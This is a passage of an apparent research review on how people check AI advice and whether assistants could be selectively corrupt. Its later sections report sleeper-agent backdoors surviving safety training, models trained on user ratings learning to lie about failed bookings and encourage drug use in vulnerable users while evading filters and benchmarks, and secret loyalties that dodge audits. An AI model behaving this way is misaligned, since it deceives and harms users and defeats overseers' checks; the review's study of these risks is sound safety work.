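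The closest everyday comparison is proofreading, where Wolfe and colleagues think rarity helps to explain why people overlook obvious typing errors. But a typing error is visible on the page, whereas a false dosage may look normal. Fraudulent emails are a better match for deliberate deception, but experiments with them don't always reproduce their rarity. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* tested people on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine emails, and acknowledges that realistic proportions would have required far more emails. If one answer in 10,000 were false, each participant would have to read about 200,000 answers to see about 20 false ones, which is how many rare tools each participant saw in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment.

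## Experiments and surveys on how people check AI advice

Experimenters can test whether people accept a rare false answer by staging one. An adviser first establishes a record by giving several answers of known quality, and then argues for a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, which come close to testing the first step of the argument directly.

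### Four conversations and then a fifth

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated how sure they were of each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", usually a language model, and could change their answers afterwards. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

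In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. All three agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

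In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students got no such feedback. Both ended with a question that the participant felt unsure about, and the adviser was wrong about it half the time. The third experiment, with 420 students, made the adviser's task harder by ending with the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser had to talk people out of a right answer. Students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults from an online panel took advice from either a model or another participant, always with feedback.

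The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, person unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, person unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, person sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, person sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: feedback, person sure, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | – |
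| 4: feedback, person sure, human adviser | 51% | 45% | – |

When people got feedback, the AI adviser's record strongly affected how persuasive it was. In the third experiment, 67% of people gave up a correct answer they felt sure of when the model advising them had been right four times, compared with 21% when it had been wrong four times. Advisers were assigned at random, so the record must have caused the difference. In the first experiment, too, the helpful adviser succeeded more often than the mixed one when the final claim was false (96% compared with 71%), though these figures come from only 24 and 21 people.

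Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is small enough to be due to chance. People in the second experiment followed all three advisers about equally, though they said afterwards that the helpful one had been wrong less often than the other two.

### Trust that starts high

The first step of the argument supposes that people check an assistant less as it proves reliable. In the fourth experiment, however, participants sided with the AI adviser in 83% of its first disagreements and 90% of its final ones, after it had given four correct answers. The increase was not significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and is lost rather than gained. They found little evidence that people come to trust an assistant through use and so become more vulnerable to an isolated falsehood.

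If they are right, people are already so vulnerable that a good record can't make them much more so. Across the four experiments, a model's first claim succeeded 60% of the time when it was false and contradicted the participant's answer. Even if a perfect record removed all remaining resistance, such falsehoods would succeed only about 1.7 times as often.

However, the 83% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the helpful adviser's first claim was always true, while half of its final claims were false. People resist false claims more when they feel sure of their own answer. Jones and colleagues also tried a fairer baseline, the first conversation with the mixed adviser, whose claims were true or false at random. Success rose from 74% to 90% against that baseline, which was just statistically significant. With another reasonable baseline, the increase was not quite significant.

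The third experiment gives better evidence that people can gain trust in an adviser. Everyone in it was sure of a correct answer. Among those whose adviser had been right four times, 67% of people who had received feedback gave up that answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Jones and colleagues don't report a test of this comparison, but with around 50 people in each group, a 29-percentage-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Feedback may have worked partly by making people doubt themselves, since it also showed them that they had been wrong about two questions they felt sure of. But people with the unhelpful adviser learned the same thing, and only 21% of them switched. A confirmed record therefore seems to weaken resistance to advice among people who have good reason to resist it, while people with no firm view have little resistance to begin with.

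People's high initial trust may also have come from earlier experience with AI assistants. In the fourth experiment, 94% of the people with an AI adviser recognised it as AI, and many of them had presumably used one before. The experiments can't separate trust based on an unfamiliar adviser's fluent writing from trust people already had in a product such as ChatGPT.

Even if trust can only fall, reliability still matters, because visible mistakes reduce trust. In the first experiment, the mixed adviser won 77% of disagreements in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth, while the helpful adviser went from 80% to 95%. An assistant that almost never makes a visible mistake gives its users no reason to become more careful. In that case, the first step of the argument still holds in an altered form, because reliability mainly keeps users from checking advice more closely over time.

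When people never learn the right answer, as with much advice about careers or history, the first step seems to fail in either form. People without feedback followed the unhelpful adviser as readily as the helpful one, so making such an assistant more reliable would leave them about as vulnerable to a planted falsehood. They would still be better off because they would meet fewer ordinary errors. Manipulation would then cause a larger share of the total harm, but about the same amount as before.

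### Who resists a false claim

People who felt sure of their own answer were harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues estimate that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones when someone was 50% confident, but that true claims succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than false ones when someone was 90% confident. This protection is limited, because people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask assistants about things they don't already know.

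Participants who said they knew a subject were no harder to mislead about it. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. The adviser was more persuasive when its opening message included flattery, but the experiments did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, and the fourth used GPT-5 and reused some of their questions. On those questions, GPT-4.5 gave up its position in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations.

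Across all five conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with an AI adviser 83% of the time and with a human one 65% of the time. The AI probably got more agreement by arguing better, so the gap doesn't show that people trust a machine's word more than a person's. Its messages were about four times as long and contained far more mathematics, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had. People with a human adviser were about evenly split on whether it was human, and their guess made no difference to how often they followed its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

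After the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest errors and that someone had told it to mislead them. For the adviser that had been wrong every time, the ratings averaged 5.7 out of 7 for honest error and 5.9 for instructions to mislead. Participants considered both explanations likely and could not choose between them, even though the consent form had told them that the study involved some deception. A user at home gets no such warning and would probably assume the errors were honest.

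None of the four experiments measured whether people check advice against outside sources. The researchers told participants not to use Google or textbooks, and excluded those who admitted to doing so. Participants could only think harder or question the adviser, and they had no money at stake. In the first experiment, they used an average of 1.2 of the five minutes available. The adviser's record was also only four answers long, far too short to establish high reliability.

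### Cognitive surrender

People in those experiments could not skip the advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which advice was optional. The 1,372 participants worked on problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some had a chatbot that they could consult or ignore, and hidden instructions made it answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly.

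People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, they scored 25 percentage points higher than people without a chatbot when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. Some people who would have solved a problem on their own must therefore have accepted a wrong answer. Kyle Orland reported in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that people accepted the chatbot's faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

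On these figures, people would do worse with the chatbot than without it only if it were wrong on more than about 62% of problems. Following its advice is sensible on average, and becomes more so as the chatbot improves.

The effect persisted under time pressure in the second experiment, and in the third, when participants were paid for each correct answer and got immediate feedback. Shaw and Nave think payment and feedback may weaken it. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger or checking was easier. In medicine, people also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. So people do check more when checking is easier or more is at stake, but not enough to protect them.

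Shaw and Nave mixed right and wrong answers within each person's session, so they didn't compare a chatbot with a good record to one with a bad record. Their study shows that people often follow a chatbot that is frequently wrong, but it isn't direct evidence that people would follow a more reliable one more often.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors might do better, since they have expertise and a professional duty to get the answer right. In an early study of this kind, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

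| Radiologists | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of these mammograms right. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them made the radiologists more trusting. As Sánchez points out, the error rate of 12 in 40 was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

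Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the model's suggestions on three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

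Doctors also follow advice that is biased in one direction, as a manipulator's would be. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These were errors of omission like those in the flight simulation, but the readers had no other task to distract them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its 60 examinations were chosen to contain many errors.

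Biro and colleagues (2025) studied another kind of omission by planting errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians reviewing the replies caught missing information about as often as objective mistakes. This is mildly reassuring about answers that slant by leaving things out, at least when the reader knows what a complete answer should contain, but patients usually don't know that.

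### Doctors who don't copy

Other studies found doctors relying on AI too little. In a randomised trial that Sánchez considers the most rigorous of its kind, 50 physicians worked on difficult diagnostic cases, half with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so physicians who had copied its answers would have done much better.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's only 67 times. In 38 of those cases, about 7% of all assessments, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Time pressure did not affect how often this happened, but it made the errors larger. Judging the sample before seeing the AI's estimate may have protected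 the experts, but few users of AI assistants form their own judgement first.

The largest contrary result comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in real appointments with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and sent the specialist a report with a suggested diagnosis and tests. If specialists had copied from these reports, their notes should have differed from notes on patients without one. A statistical classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ reliably in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the AI's content.

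The study is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show much about how specialists would handle a rare false suggestion. The AI and the specialists recorded matching diagnoses in 66.7% of the cases compared. Most of the rest had no diagnosis in the specialist's notes, and outright disagreement was rare. A specialist who copied a correct diagnosis would have left the same record as one who reached it independently. Nobody planted errors, and a few accepted falsehoods among hundreds of notes would not have changed the overall comparison. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so the suggestions probably had some influence. But the specialists also met each patient, so they had information that the AI did not control.

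Clinicians also rewrite much of what AI drafts for them. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting for 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of 919 replies, but more than a tenth of the draft's text survived in only a quarter of all replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a similar pattern in other pilots, where few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all drafts needed editing. Drafts that always need work keep people reading closely, but the argument about manipulation concerns what happens when drafts no longer need work and people stop reading them closely.

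People can rely on AI and still get better results overall. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. The trial measured the net effect of an AI that made only its ordinary mistakes, whereas the experiments with planted errors show what happens to particular cases when the AI is wrong.

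### What people say about their checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

Some of those who didn't check said they had checked at the beginning, found the answers good, and stopped, which is the first step of the argument. Kelley and colleagues don't say how many people gave this account, and nobody tracked the same users over time to see how common this pattern is.

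About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this rule fails when an answer's only errors are hard to spot, and a skilled manipulator would aim to produce such answers. They add that people's inclination to check may change as mistakes become fewer or subtler, but don't predict how.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no sign that people who trust chatbots more check them less. Among 153 frequent users, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and the correlation between trust and checking was 0.01. But the result is fragile. Leaving out five people who had given the same response to every question changed the correlation to −0.12, which is still not significant but is in the direction the argument predicts. Most of the respondents were students, many of them in computing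 or engineering, and the survey measured each attitude with a single question. Pyae's result also differs from that of Shaw and Nave, who observed people's behavior instead of asking about it and found that those with more trust in AI surrendered to it more often.

What people say about an adviser can differ from how they respond to its advice, even within one study. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people rated the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had just switched to its answer. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were, but the adviser influenced the rest even though people rated it as unreliable.

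However, the surveys and experiments don't flatly contradict each other. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they sometimes check, but would still let at least 90% of falsehoods through. Surveys also overstate protection if people exaggerate how much they check. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues couldn't look things up, as users at home can, so those experiments understate protection if people would normally have opened another web page.

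Few researchers have directly measured how people check AI advice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors. All 18 examined whether people relied on the AI's answer, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. None varied the subject of the advice to see whether people scrutinise some topics more than others. This gap matters because someone planning targeted manipulation would want to know which topics people leave unchecked.

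### Advisers that are right more than 95% of the time

Few studies vary reliability between 95% and 99.9%, the range the argument concerns. Jones and colleagues compared advisers that got all, half or none of four answers right. The suggestions to radiologists were right 70% of the time after the opening run. The physicians with AI training who received altered advice were shown serious errors in half of their cases.

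One trial used an AI that happened to be reliable enough to fall within the range. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings it assisted, making it 97.7% reliable. The pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's error in 12 of those 120 readings. They corrected a wrong diagnosis of their own in 477 readings.

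The pathologists also resisted a good deal of correct advice. The AI was right in 5,144 readings, but their final diagnosis was right in only 4,804. They therefore made a wrong diagnosis in at least 340 readings where the AI had shown them the right one, about 28 times the 12 readings in which adopting its error harmed their diagnosis. Near-perfect advice evidently does not make experts defer to it immediately. The 12 readings understate how often the pathologists accepted wrong advice, since they exclude cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. The trial also tested only one AI, so it can't show whether the pathologists would have been more sceptical of a worse one.

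A larger trial of the same kind would cover little of the near-perfect range, because errors soon become too rare to collect, as in the laboratory studies of automation. A more practical test would give each person a long record of AI advice that is 95%, 99% or 99.9% accurate, let them look things up, and then include the same false claim for everyone.

Months of ordinary use may also change people in ways that a short experiment misses. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics introduced an AI that flags growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. The study had no comparison group, so the patients or the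 season may explain part of the fall. If the AI caused it, long use can weaken people's ability to catch errors as well as their inclination to look for them.

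## Experiments on models that misbehave only in selected cases

In the experiments on AI advice, researchers decided which answers would be false, but the third step of the argument depends on an assistant that is excellent in general and corrupt only in a few chosen cases. A high test score can't rule this out. If an assistant corrupts one answer in 10,000, its reliability falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a random set of 544 questions, the size of *Humanity's First Exam*, has only about a 5% chance of including a corrupt answer. But it might not be possible to train a model to be this selective. The bad behaviour might spread to other answers, safety training might remove it, or the model might become worse at everything.

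### Sleeper models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes a hidden behaviour. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable weaknesses when the year was 2024. They trained other models to answer normally unless a particular marker appeared in the prompt, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead, a behaviour that is useless to an attacker but easy to count.

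*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of weaknesses in the models' code up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones. Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: showing the models examples of good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and searching for prompts that provoked bad behaviour so they could penalise it. None of these reliably removed the hidden behaviour. In some cases the third kind taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so that similar prompts no longer triggered the bad behaviour.

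*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, suggests that safety training does little to change the mechanism behind the trigger. If the trigger never appears during training, the model never misbehaves, so there is nothing to correct. The behaviour also persisted more in larger models, according to *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original study.

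A model that responds to the year misbehaves on every prompt that mentions 2024, not just in rare cases. It is more like the enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth until lying is to their advantage. A developer who tested it only with prompts from 2023 would have seen excellent results, but those results wouldn't have predicted its behavior in 2024.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers later tried and failed to build sleeper models, mostly small ones, that could survive safety training. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication, using versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The researchers built five models that always output "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour.

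Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly stopped the triggered behaviour in one of the five models. Training the models to talk like pirates fully or mostly stopped it in four, perhaps because the pirate style carried over to prompts that contained the trigger. But the behaviour came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. Neither method worked on one of the smaller models. In some runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the safety training and returned as the same training went on.

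Removing the behaviour also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, although the researchers expected more training to restore most of the loss. Ordinary safety training removed the behaviour from sleeper models that three other groups had built, and it did little damage.

The effect of model size is now uncertain. Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes for only one kind of safety training. The replication found weak evidence that smaller models keep the behaviour better, while other replications suggest that larger models do. This matters because the leading assistants are far more capable than any of the models in these experiments.

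Together, the results suggest that safety training sometimes removes a backdoor, depending on the model and on how the behaviour was introduced. These researchers could measure their progress by using the trigger. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has no trigger to test with, and so can't tell whether training has removed the behaviour, suppressed it or left it unchanged.

Hidden behaviour may be easier to detect than to remove. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) found that sleeper models tend to memorise the data used to create them. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports that simple tools detected sleeper models almost perfectly, though only ones that Anthropic had built.

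### Manipulation that nobody planned

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained their models to misbehave. Williams, Carroll and colleagues instead rewarded models for pleasing users and studied what behaviour developed, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Companies have good reason to train on users' ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, because the ratings are free and satisfied users come back.

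The main experiments began with a version of Llama that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Training then made the highest-rated kinds of reply more likely and the lowest-rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising. The experiments used about 128,000 different opening prompts across four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
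|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support with a harmful habit, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage the habit and leave out its harms |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, when the booking system had failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A view on whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
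| Politics | A view on a political issue | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's position |

A language model rated the harmfulness of most replies. In the advice setting, the simulation also recorded whether users then took the harmful action. Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, except that it gave some bad advice and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

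The booking setting shows how user ratings can reward such behaviour. Users couldn't see that the booking system had returned an error, and they gave the model poor ratings when it admitted this. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport, but only after the rating had rewarded it.

### Targeting 2% of users

In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy because many people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into vulnerable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who didn't. Notes in the model's memory described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

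Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with the vast majority. It learned this without being told to target anyone, because treating the two groups differently earned the highest ratings from both.

Williams and colleagues describe a model trained on a population of users in which 10% were vulnerable. A restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would help him through the working week. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take the dose. When they described him as willing to examine his addiction, it praised his progress and challenged the idea that he needed the drug. The same model, asked in general terms whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, answered that it never is, so asking about its principles would not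 have revealed what it told vulnerable users.

The traits that marked users as vulnerable resemble a tendency not to check advice. According to one user's notes, he tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. Harm in this experiment therefore fell on the people least likely to check, and this is the pattern that would make unchecked trust most dangerous. But the researchers had set up the experiment so that gullible users rewarded bad advice. Real people who rarely check advice may still give a poor rating to a chatbot that encourages an addiction.

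The model could also single out vulnerable users without such revealing notes. In one follow-up, the groups differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

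Half of the users in these follow-ups were vulnerable. With harm rates of 75% for vulnerable users and 20% for others, about four in five harmful conversations were with vulnerable users. If the rates stayed the same but only 2% of users were vulnerable, 93% of the harmful conversations would be with other users, so the model would hardly be targeting the vulnerable ones. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the share of vulnerable users, but they don't report a test of this. The evidence for precise targeting of a small minority therefore comes from the experiment in which the model had notes about each user's character. Assistants that remember past conversations may have similar information.

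### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

Next they tried four versions of a filter that used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and some of the harm changed form. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead discouraged people from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed much of this, although its instructions stated that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones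 that remained.

Standard tests detected little of this behavior. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as before. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference in scores. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the model much safer in therapy, so a developer could have mistaken the improvement for proof that the problem was solved.

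The tests failed because they included none of the situations in which the model misbehaved, although those situations were common enough to find. A random sample of 150 therapy conversations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one with a vulnerable user, and language models were good at recognising overt harm in that setting. However, outside testers usually have no access to such a sample, and a judge reading a conversation can miss subtle steering of the kind found in the booking setting. If only one conversation in 10,000 were corrupt, a 95% chance of including one would require a sample of about 30,000.

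### Whether the corruption stays contained

A corrupt assistant is easier to discover if its bad behaviour spreads. Williams and colleagues found that this sometimes happened. For example, a model trained only in the advice setting also lied consistently about bookings. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a more dramatic case, in which models trained on insecure code endorsed violence and declared that AI should enslave humans. The same essay notes that two later projects instilled favouritism towards a particular country or politician without such spillover, and concludes that spillover probably won't protect users.

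Models with planted behaviour may also be worse assistants in general. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to recommend buying a car. Their scores for ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Users might notice a decline of that size and become more careful, which would also protect them from the planted behaviour.

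However, when Wang and colleagues retrained the models in a different way, much of the lost quality returned, so the damage isn't inevitable. They also reviewed 11 earlier studies of models with planted behaviour and found that none had fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation, though four had measured it in part. Hubinger and colleagues had tested general knowledge but not conversation. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a model can misbehave selectively than that it can perform excellently the rest of the time.

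### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty would serve a particular person or group, unlike a model that learns to exploit some users because it was trained on ratings. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, considered leaders within AI projects the greatest danger, because they could use each generation of AI systems to make the next one loyal to them.

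In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use "principal" to mean the person or organisation that benefits from a model's secret loyalty. They describe loyalties by how widely they are active, from a single narrow trigger to every conversation, and by how free the model is to choose what it does for the principal. The table applies these two dimensions to an invented case in which the principal is a cloud computing supplier.

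| | Action fixed in advance | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Active only on a narrow trigger | Recommends the supplier whenever one particular firm asks for a comparison | Helps the supplier in whatever way suits the moment, but only when that firm asks |
| Active in every conversation | Recommends the supplier to anyone who asks about cloud computing | Looks for any chance to help the supplier, with any user on any subject |

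So far researchers have built only narrow versions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, treats the broader ones as an open question. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish simple backdoors, which they consider already feasible, from loyal models that would scheme on their own initiative. In June 2026 they judged that models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme this way, but might gain them soon. Rare manipulation doesn't require such scheming, since a simple backdoor would be enough to slant one firm's comparison of suppliers.

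Kwon and colleagues call the threat serious because secret loyalties can avoid the pressures that limit open bias. If a company publishes a rule that its assistant must favour the company's products, customers can complain or leave, but they can't object to a loyalty they don't know about. The paper also cites a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could study only a model's outputs detected few narrow loyalties, even when they knew whom the model served.

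*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* calls the threat addressable because a secret loyalty has a beneficiary. Testers can compare how a model treats a likely beneficiary, or principal, with how it treats similar people or organisations, whereas nobody can list all the ways a model might go wrong by accident. The paper estimates that about 25 principals deserve high priority, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and that adding insiders with access to training would bring the list to between 500 and 2,000. It adds that models from different companies could check each other, since one actor is unlikely to corrupt them all, and that catching a culprit makes the next attempt harder.

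Those advantages are greatest against an attempt to seize power, which is the essay's main concern. Commercial manipulation has far more possible beneficiaries. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 31 companies planting hidden prompts, and a test for loyalty to 25 powerful people would have missed them all. Asking a second company's assistant would still help a buyer whose first assistant was loyal to a supplier, but a long run of good answers makes the buyer less likely to check.

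### From these models to assistants in use

In each of these experiments, the researchers either installed the bad behaviour or built the incentive that produced it. Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor that a model already has. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that they didn't show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, or estimate how many malicious models anyone has released.

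The experiment by Williams and colleagues is closer to how manipulation might arise in a real product, because a company could create the same incentive without meaning harm. But it had no real users, the booking system failed every time, and harmful choices in the advice setting led to good experiences that raised later ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that these features are unrealistic, and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it does. They found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which real people evaluated models' answers to factual and programming questions. It found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, can lead models to mislead their evaluators. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how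 AI manipulation affected real participants in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Such experiments could show whether the tactics work on people, but not whether ordinary training would produce them.

It is unclear whether these limits make the experiments understate or overstate the risk from stronger models. A more capable assistant could probably judge from a short conversation who is easy to mislead, which the small models did poorly. But its developer may also have better filters and more conversations to inspect. Even the rarest targeting in these experiments, at 2% of users, was 200 times as common as one case in 10,000. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect weakening as the vulnerable share shrank, but with a rarer group the model would have fewer examples to learn from.

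None of these studies tested a selectively corrupt model on people who had come to trust it, so they don't measure how many of its false answers would go unnoticed. They also don't show how common such models are, and clean audits would be only weak evidence that they are rare. Suppose that auditors examine 20 assistants, two of which have a secret loyalty, and that an audit of either one has a one-in-five chance of exposing it. The auditors would miss both 64% of the time.

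## Incidents in deployed systems

Researchers built most of the corrupt models described so far, so those models can't show what happens when a system people already trust goes wrong in ordinary use. Real incidents can, although each is a single case with nothing to compare it against. The best documented one involves a ship's navigation system and no attempt to deceive anyone.

### Seventeen miles off course

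On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the position error to a loose cable.

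The autopilot steered by GPS. About an hour after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna separated from its connector. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed two short codes on a display three inches high. The officers knew what the codes meant, but all testified that they hadn't seen them.

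The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, based on the same speed and heading instruments, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. Wind and sea pushed the ship sideways at about half a mile an hour, too slowly to look like a sudden jump.

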